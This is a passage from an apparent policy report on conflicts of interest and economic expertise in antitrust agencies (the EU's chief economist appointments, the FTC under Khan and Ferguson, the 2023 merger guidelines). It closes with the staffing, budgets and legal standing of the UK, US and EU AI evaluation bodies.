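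Consultants reply that clients pay them to turn research into usable advice. This is fair, since a count of articles doesn't measure whether a report to an agency was accurate. The agencies also give their economists time for research. Valletti also cites a 2024 review of existing studies, in which prices rose after 52 percent of approved mergers, and compares this to tossing a coin. But the mergers in such studies aren't a typical sample, and the agencies, including Valletti's own, share the blame for approving them.

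### Two disputes in Brussels in 2023

Pierre Régibeau became the Commission's chief competition economist in 2019, moving directly from Charles River Associates, where he was a vice president. In April 2023 *Politico* reported that he was in talks to join Compass Lexecon when his term ended that September. Compass Lexecon was then acting for Apple and Google in cases before his department. One of *Politico*'s sources said he would avoid competition cases and do mainly academic research.

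Five campaign groups asked the Commission to forbid its chief economist, Pierre Régibeau, from joining the consulting firm Compass Lexecon. Their letter, Balanced Economy Project's *Regarding the possible move of Chief Economist Pierre Régibeau to Compass Lexecon*, argued that the firm would benefit from his inside knowledge whatever his official duties were. They also asked whether he had withdrawn from cases involving the firm and whether the Commission had cut off his access to confidential files.

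The Balanced Economy Project's *Civil society letter on Chief Competition Economist* records that Régibeau replied through *Politico* in July. He said that most consulting firms had asked informally about his plans, and that he had told them he did not intend to do competition consulting for anyone. He said he had put off formal talks until after his term and did not intend to work again, for a firm or on his own, on any competition case within the Commission's powers. The Commission referred to this statement and said that it had robust procedures. Régibeau's promise met the main objection, if he kept it. But his answer confirmed that consultancies had been asking about his plans while he was advising on cases in which such firms regularly submit evidence.

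The European Commission's *Appointment of new Chief Competition Economist* (2023) announced on 11 July that Fiona Scott Morton, an American professor at Yale, was to succeed him on 1 September. She had led the Antitrust Division's economists in 2011 and 2012 and was a senior consultant at Charles River Associates.

In May, before the appointment, campaign groups had warned the Commission about her consulting work. She had often advised large technology companies, several of which the Commission was investigating. She could have stayed out of cases she had worked on, but then the department would have had to do some of its most important work without its chief economist. The objection was reasonable, but it applied to others too. Régibeau had come from the same consultancy, as had the heads of both units in the chief economist's team.

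The louder objection was that she was American. President Emmanuel Macron and other French politicians asked why the EU needed a foreigner for the post just as it began to enforce new laws against American technology companies. Her defenders, including the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, argued that the Commission should hire the best economist available. Whether she had a financial conflict of interest depended on her clients, not her nationality.

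Scott Morton withdrew on 19 July, citing the controversy over the choice of a non-European, so the Commission never had to decide how much consulting work should disqualify a chief economist. When it advertised the post again in 2024, it required EU citizenship.

### The rules in 2026 and the alternatives

American law mainly restricts former officials' contact with their old colleagues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Former officials may never represent anyone before their old agency on a specific matter they handled personally. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only pending under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their agency about anything. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions*, a guide updated in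 May 2026, lists the lifetime and one-year bans as current law. Officials negotiating for a job must also withdraw from matters that affect the prospective employer, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains.

The one-year ban still allows former officials to give advice behind the scenes. It therefore restricts an economist less than a lobbyist, because a colleague can present the economist's analysis to the agency.

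The EU's rule is broader on paper. Article 16 of its staff regulations lets the Commission bar former officials from taking a job within two years of leaving if the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the Commission's interests. But the Commission approves 99 percent of requests to take private-sector jobs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

Longer cooling-off periods might achieve little. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), Kalmenovitz and colleagues use their model to estimate that extending the American one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of staff by 0.13 percent. The effect is small partly because officials can keep their pay below the threshold for the ban. According to Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law imposed a similar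 ban on them. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials halves leniency, but also reduces the supply of staff by 4.1 percent. These estimates come from simulations, and leniency is hard to detect in an economist's judgement about a merger, though separate memoranda and merger retrospectives make that judgement easier to check.

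De Chiara and Schwarz propose making the ban depend on what the official reported. In their model, a firm wants permission for an activity that is usually safe, and an expert looks for evidence of danger. Suppose the activity is worth $10 million to the firm and has a 20 percent chance of causing $30 million of damage. The expected damage is $6 million, so the government should allow the activity unless the expert finds evidence of danger. An expert who finds evidence may hide it in return for a job. Under a conditional ban, the firm may hire only experts who reported evidence against it, so hiding evidence no longer leads to a job. The conditional ban usually does better than a blanket one because it still lets some experts take their skills to industry.

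The idea would be hard to use in merger control. Most mergers are harmless, so most economists would recommend approval and lose the right to move, which comes close to a blanket ban. The model also assumes that experts can hide evidence but can't invent it. An economist predicting prices after a merger has much more freedom than that, and one who wanted to leave would have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

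LobbyControl's *agenda to end conflicts of interest at DG Competition* concentrates on the Commission's procedures. The German campaign group wants the Commission to limit the length of submissions and publish their titles, authors and clients. Disclosure would take little effort and would let outsiders check whether the same consultancy had argued the opposite in another case. Page limits are riskier because companies could tell a court that the Commission had refused to hear their evidence.

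LobbyControl also wants more permanent jobs on the chief economist's team, so that its members aren't looking for work while they handle cases. This is a sensible way to reduce the pressure, though fewer newly trained economists would join. Beaty recommends that the American agencies raise pay and promote more from within, but concedes that government salaries will never match those of private firms. A raise might still keep economists who like public service but are thinking of leaving.

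*Two Cheers for the Revolving Door* (Calkins and Straus, 2025) defends the movement of staff between government and the private sector, with some reservations. Calkins and Straus traced the careers of top government antitrust lawyers and argue that agencies need talent that is often found in private firms. Even the Biden administration, which was wary of the revolving door, recruited many lawyers from private practice. Calkins and Straus still think the rules on jobs after government could be tougher, and they are struck by how many FTC commissioners leave for corporate law firms without having come from one. Their argument for outside recruits probably applies to economists too. Agencies can also borrow economists from universities, but many professors consult as well, as the careers of the Antitrust Division's chief economists show.

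## The dispute over reliance on a single school of economics

Agency economists might see mergers much as companies do even if none of them wanted a consulting job. Most learned similar theories at similar universities, so an agency that relies on them could take on the blind spots of their training. This is the risk of an intellectual monoculture, which is dependence on one discipline or one school within it.

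### Three versions of the charge

By the 1960s the Supreme Court had read several aims into the antitrust laws. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) lists protecting small traders from bigger rivals, curbing inequality and limiting the influence of large businesses. Supporters of the Chicago school persuaded judges and officials to replace these aims with a single one, consumer welfare, which in practice came to mean mainly prices and output.

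Cases also became harder to win, because courts moved more practices from per se rules to the rule of reason. The law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 rule-of-reason cases and found that plaintiffs had lost 221, nearly always because they failed to show harm to competition. Lancieri, Posner and Zingales (2022), in *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement*, cite this as a sign of how hard the courts had made these cases to win. Many of the lawsuits may have been weak, but it is hard to believe that only one deserved to win.

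The term "consumer welfare" is ambiguous. Robert Bork, who popularised it, counted companies' gains as well as shoppers', while the agencies have generally looked at customers' interests. Bork's version would favour the newspaper merger in the example based on Williamson's analysis, and a version that counts only readers' interests would oppose it. Neither version accounts for the worry that one owner would control all the local news.

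Marc Eisner, Elizabeth Popp Berman and Lina Khan are often cited together on this subject, but they make different claims. Eisner's 1991 book, *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics*, mostly explains why antitrust policy changed. He argues that the agencies changed from within as they hired better-trained economists and gave them a formal role in choosing cases, so policy was already shifting before Reagan took office.

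In *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Berman describes how officials came to judge policies mainly by their efficiency, a style of reasoning broader than any one school of economics. LPE Project's review of the book, *The Economics of Reaction*, stresses that the Chicago school did not introduce this style into antitrust, although conservatives did the most to change policy with it. Berman explains in a Niskanen Center interview, *Did Economists Move Democrats to the Right*, that once agencies adopted the style, they asked for more people trained in it, and universities supplied them. She objects to the style itself, so her criticism would apply even if every economist at the FTC wanted stricter enforcement.

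In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a law student, Khan criticised the legal test, arguing that a focus on short-term prices misses how online platforms gain power. One of her examples is Quidsi, which ran Diapers.com. After Quidsi turned down an approach from Amazon, Amazon cut its nappy prices by up to 30 percent. Quidsi sold itself to Amazon in 2010, and Amazon later reduced its discounts. To win a predatory pricing case, a plaintiff has to prove that prices were below cost and that the company was likely to recover its losses later. Khan thought this was nearly impossible to prove against a company that sells millions of products and changes their prices constantly.

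The three would therefore want different things from an agency. Hiring economists from another school would do little to address Berman's concern, and the problem Khan identifies would remain until courts changed the test.

### The defence

Former FTC chairman Timothy Muris and former FTC general counsel Jonathan Nuechterlein wrote an article answering critics who say that efficiency displaced the opportunities of small producers. The article is part of a larger defence of the consumer welfare test. *Consumer Welfare & the Rule of Law* (2020), also part of that defence, finds little evidence that lax enforcement caused the trends critics complain of, and says the critics' proposals repeat ones that lawyers and economists debated 50 years ago. Muris and a contributor to the 2020 article both taught at George Mason University's law school, long a centre of Chicago-style scholarship, and Muris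 and Nuechterlein worked for a corporate law firm.

Their case for a common test is still good. An official told to protect shoppers, small shops and democracy at once can justify almost any decision. Justice Stewart made this complaint about merger law in 1966. Economics can also show whether a rule serves aims other than low prices, as Scherer's evidence on the Robinson-Patman Act did.

The critics have some historical support. Bougette, Deschamps and Marty (2015), in *When Economics Met Antitrust*, found that economics had only a minor influence on the first American antitrust laws. But a law can use a concept that its drafters understood poorly. Shapiro (2022) told a congressional committee that "competition is inherently an economic concept".

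Economists also disagree about antitrust. According to The New Republic, Fiona Scott Morton mocked colleagues who urge enforcers to be humble, saying that "humble" means "I don't want to enforce the antitrust laws".

Exclusive contracts show how much the choice of theory matters. Suppose a monopolist sells to ten shops and a cheaper competitor wants to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, each shop is $10 worse off and the monopolist earns $6 from each. Chicago school economists argued that the monopolist can't gain by paying shops to deal only with it, because each would want at least $10 to sign but earns the monopolist only $6. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley found a gap in this argument in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). If the competitor needs six shops to cover its costs, the monopolist has to sign only five. It pays them $50 in total, keeps the competitor out and earns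 $60 from all ten. Shops that expect the others to sign anyway will accept even less.

This work belongs to what lawyers call the post-Chicago school, which uses game theory to study how firms can shut out rivals and often supports stricter enforcement. But Glick and Bush point out in *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School* (2023) that post-Chicago economists kept the consumer welfare standard. The disagreement among economists is therefore a good answer to people who say the profession always favours big companies, but it doesn't answer Berman's argument.

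### A two-week course for judges

The best evidence that economics can change officials' decisions comes from judges. From 1976 to 1998 the law professor Henry Manne's centre ran a two-week economics course for federal judges and paid for their stay at a beachside hotel. Almost half of all federal judges eventually attended. Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson both taught there. According to George Priest, another instructor, the organisers had liberal economists teach only uncontroversial topics such as supply and demand.

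Ash and colleagues wanted to know whether the course changed how judges ruled. Judges who never attended were a poor comparison because their decisions were already following a different trend. The study therefore compares each judge before and after the course with colleagues who took it in other years. For much of the period more judges applied than the course could take, and places went to whoever applied first, so the exact year was partly a matter of luck. This is the difference-in-differences method of the hospital studies, adapted to judges. In simplified form, the equation is:

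*Y* = *J* + *C* + γ*POST* + β*X* + ε

*Y* is a decision, such as a vote against a government agency. *J* is the judge's usual tendency, and *C* is anything that affected all judges on the same court in the same year. *POST* is 1 once the judge has taken the course, so γ measures the effect of attending. *X* and ε mean the same as in the hospital equation. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should get similar cases.

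After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, though this effect faded. They became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. Judges in criminal trials became about 6 percentage points more likely to imprison convicted defendants.

These are large effects for two weeks of teaching, and the finding on agencies is less secure than it looks from the headline number. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they took the course. The result also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each vote rather than to each judge's year of work. Ash and colleagues estimate that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings since the 1970s, but this relies on a long-run effect of 5 points that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

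The results for antitrust are weaker still. The basic short-run estimate is that the course made judges 1.3 points more likely to rule against the party bringing an antitrust claim. This is based on only 313 votes, so the margin of error runs from about 29 points less likely to 31 points more likely. Most of the long-run estimates also point towards leniency, but few are statistically significant. An earlier working paper by Ash and colleagues listed laxer antitrust enforcement among its main findings, but the abstract of the version published in 2026 does not.

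This gap was surprising because antitrust had helped Manne raise money for the course. He recalled sending 11 large corporations a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust. Ten sent $10,000 within weeks, and the last followed soon afterwards.

The study is weak evidence about agency economists. Judges who take a short course are generalists meeting new ideas, while FTC economists chose to spend years learning them. The course also taught one version of economics, which emphasized the costs of regulation. Still, the study suggests that a body of ideas can change how experienced officials decide, and that it matters who selects the teachers.

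### Ideas or business influence

Lancieri and colleagues think both admirers and critics of the Chicago school give it too much credit for the decline in Justice Department cases about monopolisation, exclusion of rivals and restrictions on dealers. The department brought at least 221 such cases from 1955 to 1979, or about nine a year, and 22 from 1980 to 1997, or about one a year. In the later period it brought many more criminal cases, mostly against price fixing by smaller firms.

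They first looked for democratic support for the change and found almost none. Polls showed no public demand for weaker enforcement, and Congress passed no law ordering it. At confirmation hearings, most nominees to the agencies and the Supreme Court promised to enforce the antitrust laws or avoided the question. David Souter praised the laws at his hearing but, as a justice, voted against enforcement in 20 of 23 cases.

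In "Throttling Back on Antitrust", a 1980 memorandum to Reagan's transition team, the Chicago scholars Richard Posner and George Stigler advised the new administration to weaken enforcement through appointments and budget cuts, because asking Congress to do so would antagonise influential groups. Lancieri and colleagues don't know whether anyone acted on the memorandum, but its advice matches what followed fairly well.

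Lancieri and colleagues then ask who influenced the appointed officials. They argue that if officials had followed the best economics, policy would have changed again when post-Chicago theories overtook the older ones in universities in the 1980s and 1990s, but it mostly didn't. Big companies benefited from weak enforcement, and from the 1970s they had more reason to seek it, because foreign competition was cutting their profits and the government was trying to break up IBM and AT&T. They also had more means to seek it. In 1974 labour had more than twice as many campaign funds as corporations, but by 1985 corporations had more than four for every labour fund.

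The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because courts follow precedents and officials tend to keep using what they learned when they were young, so old ideas can outlast their standing in universities. In *The Price of Efficiency*, a review of Berman's book, Niefer (2022) credits Berman with showing how institutions entrenched the consumer welfare standard.

Lancieri and colleagues also point out that productivity grew more slowly after 1970, contrary to what the Chicago school had promised. Glick (2019), in *Antitrust and Economic History*, argues that the economy did far better under the active antitrust policies of the late 1930s to the 1960s. Neither comparison separates the effects of antitrust from those of other changes, such as oil prices and the decline of unions. Even if weaker enforcement did hurt growth, officials might have sincerely believed in a mistaken theory.

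Lancieri and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that lobbying reduced enforcement. They cite a study of 370 mergers in which buyers that increased their lobbying before announcing a deal were more likely to get a favourable response from the agencies. But companies may lobby most when they have reason to expect one.

Jonathan Baker, a former head of the FTC's economics bureau, replied in ProMarket that any theory based on business influence must also explain why enforcement was strict from the 1940s to the 1960s, when big companies were powerful. He sees antitrust as a political settlement that properly relies on economic evidence. Eleanor Fox, another law professor, accepted much of the account of corporate influence but doubted that judges and officials had misled the Senate about their views. People do change their minds in office, and nominees' vague promises are compatible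 with many kinds of enforcement.

The two explanations also overlap, as Manne's fundraising shows. Companies paid to spread ideas that suited them, and some judges found those ideas persuasive.

Career economists hardly appear in this research. Its career data cover FTC commissioners and heads of the Antitrust Division, and its voting data cover Supreme Court justices. Its one detail about the FTC's economics bureau is that the bureau lost about 115 full-time jobs in the 1980s, which complicates the usual account that economists were taking over in that decade. About half of the losses came from cuts to research on whole industries. The remaining economists spent nearly all their time on cases, so their influence on those cases could have grown while the bureau shrank. But they had less time for research that might have shown whether their theories were wrong.

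### Economists at the FTC under Lina Khan

Khan became chair of the FTC in June 2021. People called her and her allies New Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who distrusted concentrated private power. In July the FTC voted three to two to withdraw a 2015 policy statement that tied its power over unfair competition to consumer welfare. In September, by the same margin, it withdrew its 2020 guidelines on vertical mergers, which join a company and its supplier. Michael Vita, a senior economist, was on the team that drafted the guidelines, according to a biographical note in a column by Froeb and Vita (2024).

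The September decision led to an argument about basic economics. Suppose a manufacturer buys a part from a monopolist and sells a finished machine. It would sell 100 machines at a price of zero, and one fewer for each dollar it charges. Neither company has any other costs. The supplier charges $50 for the part, the manufacturer charges $75 for the machine, and together they earn $1,875 on 25 sales. If they merge, only one company adds a markup. It charges $50, sells 50 machines and earns $2,500, so both the company and its customers gain.

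The FTC's majority wrote that a merger removes a double markup only in very specific cases, such as when one single-product monopoly buys another. Shapiro and the law professor Herbert Hovenkamp replied in ProMarket that this was wrong as economic theory, because two markups can exist wherever both companies have some power over prices. The majority could have made a better case by pointing out that companies can often avoid the double markup with a contract, and that a merged firm may charge its competitors more for the parts it supplies. The FTC's economists could have told the commissioners this, but the public doesn't know whether anyone asked them.

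Other reports suggested that economists were losing influence. In February 2022 *Politico* reported that Marta Wosinska, the head of the economics bureau, had resigned after a dispute over a proposed study of pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for health insurers. But discontent extended beyond economists. In the government's annual staff survey, the share of FTC employees who said that senior leaders maintained high standards of honesty and integrity fell from 87 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2021.

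Froeb discussed what he saw as the New Brandeisians' failures in an interview with the Hoover Institution. He had consulted for large technology companies and pharmacy benefit managers, which Khan's FTC was investigating or suing. An article in The Sling described such criticism as complaints from believers in a "faith" called consumer welfare, which it said Khan and her colleagues wanted to replace with modern economics and the original aims of the law.

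Khan hired economists who shared some of her views. John Kwoka, whose research on completed mergers had found that enforcement was too weak, became her chief economic adviser. Aviv Nevo, a well-known academic, later ran the bureau. So part of what critics called a loss of influence for economics was a loss of influence for particular economists. Nobody has published figures like Coate's for these years, so we can't say how often the commissioners overruled their staff.

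### The 2023 merger guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department published draft merger guidelines in July 2023 and the final version that December. Earlier guidelines had mostly explained the agencies' economic methods. The new ones also cited court decisions that had never been overturned, many of them from the 1960s.

The 2023 merger guidelines restored some of the thresholds from Baxter's time. The 2010 guidelines had presumed a merger harmful only if it raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 200 points to above 2,500. The 2023 version lowered these thresholds to 100 and 1,800. It also presumed harm if the merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the index would rise by more than 100 points.

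In a market of six firms with shares of 25, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, a merger between two of the smallest would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 200 points, from 1,950 to 2,150. Under the 2010 guidelines, this merger would have deserved a close look, but the agencies would not have presumed that it was harmful. Under the 2023 guidelines, they would presume harm, though the firms could still try to rebut the presumption.

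Lowering the limits was not a rejection of economics. Lancieri and colleagues write that the agencies had chosen the higher 2010 limits to match the cases they were already bringing, and that neither theory nor evidence supported those limits.

Many economists were more concerned about the draft's reasoning. Shapiro, who had helped write the 2010 guidelines, argued in ProMarket that the draft had dropped their central principle, that mergers should not create or strengthen market power. He feared that courts would find the new guidelines less useful without it. The final version moved the economists' tools, including the price-increase test that Baxter had introduced, from appendices into the main text. Nevo and Susan Athey, another leading academic, led the economists at the two agencies when it came out. The changes suggest that economists still had some influence, both inside the agencies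 and as outside critics.

### The results in court

Khan's FTC lost several prominent cases. In early 2023 a judge refused to stop Meta from buying Within, which made a virtual reality fitness app. That July another judge let Microsoft buy the games company Activision Blizzard, partly because she found that the FTC's economic expert had used unsupported assumptions in his model. In August 2024 a judge in Texas struck down an FTC rule banning most contracts that stop workers from joining a competitor. That decision concerned the agency's legal powers, so better economics would probably not have changed the outcome.

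The FTC also won important cases. In late 2024 it stopped the fashion group Tapestry from buying Capri, which owned Michael Kors, and the supermarket chain Kroger from buying Albertsons. The judges in both cases relied on fairly conventional evidence about market shares and competition between the merging firms. In the Kroger case the FTC had also argued that the merger would weaken unions' bargaining power, but the judge based her ruling on the harm to shoppers. Other companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, abandoned deals after the FTC sued.

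Khan's wins and losses can't show whether she chose her cases well, because an agency that brings only safe cases will win more often, and she had said openly that she was willing to lose some. The results do suggest that courts had not moved as far from the consumer welfare test as she had. Even if an agency stops using its economists' methods, it still has to respond to the other side's economists in court.

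Khan's FTC also revived enforcement of the Robinson-Patman Act, which its economists had opposed for decades. It sued the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's in December 2024 and PepsiCo in January 2025, accusing both of giving large chains better terms than small shops. Under her successor, Andrew Ferguson, the agency dropped the PepsiCo case in May 2025 but continued the one against Southern Glazer's.

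### The FTC since January 2025

In February 2025 Ferguson told staff that the 2023 guidelines would stay in force, though many people had expected him to scrap them. He said that agencies and businesses need stability, and that guidelines lose their value if every new administration rewrites them. Judge Pitts was still using the 2023 guidelines in the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case in August 2026.

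The new leadership did not simply return to the Chicago school either. Mark Meador, a Republican who joined the FTC in 2025, described economics in *The Role of Economics in Antitrust Adjudication* as a source of useful benchmarks such as price, output and quality. He added that economics is no substitute for legal analysis and that models are valid only when they rest on credible evidence. Few economists would disagree, but his position leaves open who decides whether the evidence is credible.

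Economic evidence also decided the FTC's biggest loss of these years. The agency had accused Meta of keeping a monopoly in social networking by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The case began in Trump's first term and continued under Khan. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly, relying partly on evidence that many people spent their time on TikTok and YouTube when they couldn't use Meta's apps.

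Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the FTC's staff to about 1,100, from about 1,300 the previous autumn. Cuts of this size would make it harder for the economics bureau to do research alongside casework, as the cuts of the 1980s did.

The FTC also lost its minority-party commissioners as a source of disagreement. Under Khan, Republican commissioners published dissents, sometimes objecting to a lack of economic analysis. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling allows future presidents to do the same. When all the commissioners belong to one party, the economists' separate memorandum may contain the only formal objection they read.

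### Hiring technologists

Some agencies have tried to broaden their expertise by hiring people from other fields. The FTC opened an Office of Technology in February 2023 under its chief technology officer, Stephanie Nguyen. The office's staff, including software engineers, data scientists and security specialists, helped lawyers with investigations and advised the commissioners on policy. In January 2025 the office produced a report on partnerships between large cloud computing companies and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, using documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide.

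Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started earlier and built a larger team. In 2018 it recruited Stefan Hunt from the country's financial regulator to set up a Data, Technology and Analytics unit, which grew to about 50 people, including data scientists, data engineers and behavioural scientists. Hunt had a doctorate in economics, and his successor, Karen Croxson, was also an economist, so the unit added new skills but was still led by economists.

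For a 2020 report on online platforms, the CMA obtained a week of British search records from Google and Bing. It concluded that Google's much larger volume of searches probably helped it give better answers, especially to unusual queries. A study of prices could not have shown this, since both search engines are free.

The unit also worked on Google's plan to block third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people across websites. The CMA worried that the plan would help Google's own advertising business, and in 2022 Google made binding promises about how it would proceed. The unit's specialists helped design tests of the replacement technology and allowed the CMA to question Google's engineers on more equal terms. Google dropped the plan in 2025 and the CMA released Google from its promises, so nobody will know whether they would have protected competition. Neither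 agency has published an evaluation that compares its decisions with and without technologists.

Hiring from several disciplines mainly changes what an agency can find out, while hiring economists from several schools changes how it interprets its findings. An engineer may notice that a rival search engine needs more data to improve, which an economist working from prices would miss. In the cereals case, a team with more Chicago economists would have had the same figures on profits and advertising but would probably have seen less reason to sue.

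Neither kind of variety helps much if people with different views can't express them or if nobody in charge takes them seriously. Williamson had different training from Turner and could advise him directly, but still lost the argument over *Schwinn*. An embedded engineer may not even get to argue the point with the person in charge. When the FTC announced its Office of Technology, it did not promise the staff anything like the economists' separate memorandum, so a commissioner might never learn that an engineer on a case disagreed with the lawyers.

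## Government AI evaluation bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

The engineers in the FTC's Office of Technology joined an agency that lawyers had mostly run. At an AI evaluation body, scientists and engineers do the main work, and officials who know less about the technology decide what to do with the results. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one. Britain's has many testers but depends on developers' cooperation. The EU body gained strong legal powers in August 2026 but, according to one outside study, may not have enough people to use them. The American body has a small budget, and its mission has moved away from safety.

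### The UK AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government turned a small team called the Foundation Model Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

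AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so ministers could change its role or close it without new legislation. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would get statutory powers. The minister did not promise any and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. A minister gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges.

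The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and more than 100 by June 2026, when its budget was £66 million a year, according to AISI. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing.

In June 2026 AISI advertised for a director to help lead its staff of about 200. The salary was £100,000 to £162,500, plus a pension contribution of about 29 percent. That is good pay for a British civil servant, but a leading AI company can offer a senior person much more. The government expected the new director to stay for three years, but this was not binding. Applicants had to pass security checks. The job was open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and some EU citizens. The European Commission had stricter nationality rules when it advertised for a chief competition economist in 2024.

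AISI has had three heads in its first three years. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Ilott stayed in government and was chosen that same month to lead an AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's new office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), so someone who knows the testers' work now works close to the Prime Minister.

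The June advertisement described two equal leaders. A chief research officer would run the science, while the director would run policy, national security work and operations. The director would also advise ministers, in cooperation with the chief research officer. If the two disagreed about how dangerous a model was, ministers might hear only the compromise they had reached. Froeb, Pautler and Röller saw the same problem in competition agencies where lawyers and economists submit a single recommendation.

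AISI has more access to the Prime Minister than its formal place in a department suggests. It has "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office, according to its 2026 job notice *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Until September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In November its leaders wrote directly to the Prime Minister and published the letter on the institute's website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). One of them, chief strategy officer Nate Burnikell, is an official who has worked there since it was a taskforce, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

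Members of Parliament have found the institute harder to reach. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for a meeting, and almost two months passed before anyone confirmed it. De Zoete was new in the job, which may explain some of the delay. But the institute has no statute, so Parliament can hardly check it without getting a meeting.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

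The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute at the same time as Britain announced its own. The US institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the department as saying CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research.

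The American change went further than Britain's. CAISI still tests models, but its focus areas in March 2026 included spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China, according to a NIST presentation (2026). NIST also expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI's testers may therefore find it awkward to publish bad results about products that their own organisation is supposed to help sell. FTC economists who reported that a merger was harmful did not have to promote the merging companies abroad as well.

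CAISI's budget is $11.0 million, and the administration asked Congress to raise it to $28.0 million for 2027, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by about $115 million, so the administration clearly favoured CAISI. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's current operating budget at $15 million. AISI's budget is roughly six to eight times as large, depending on which figure is used.

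Both sides of the budget argument in Washington agree that CAISI needs more funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who was sponsoring a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Without such a law, a future Commerce Secretary could rename or redirect CAISI as easily as Lutnick did.

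NIST does not list CAISI's staff separately in those budget slides. AISI spends about £330,000 a year per staff member, including computing and grants, and at that rate $11 million would support about 25 people. This is only a rough guide, because CAISI may borrow people and equipment from the rest of NIST. CAISI was still recruiting AI experts in March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

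CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking the job, and the Commerce Department put NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge while it looked for a successor (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). The president appoints NIST's director, subject to Senate confirmation (House Science Committee briefing, 2026). A finding by CAISI's testers therefore has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reaches the White House, unless someone at the White House asks for it directly.

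### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The office is a regulator as well as a testing body. It deals directly with general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include those behind popular chatbots. Other authorities enforce other parts of the act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

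The law took effect in stages, which has caused some confusion about what the office can do. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as explained by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The EU also postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is built into a regulated product. That delay does not affect the office's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

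Those powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the office. Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became the office's first head in 2024. Like the economists in DG Competition, its staff work under the Commission's general employment rules and have the same kind of political superiors. A tester who finds a dangerous ability has to persuade the Commission to act on it.

The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, Lawfare reports, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office with too few specialists would have to accept much of what developers tell it, however much information the law lets it demand.

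### What a developer has to hand over

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because the developers let them. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but in May, according to Research Professional News, a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

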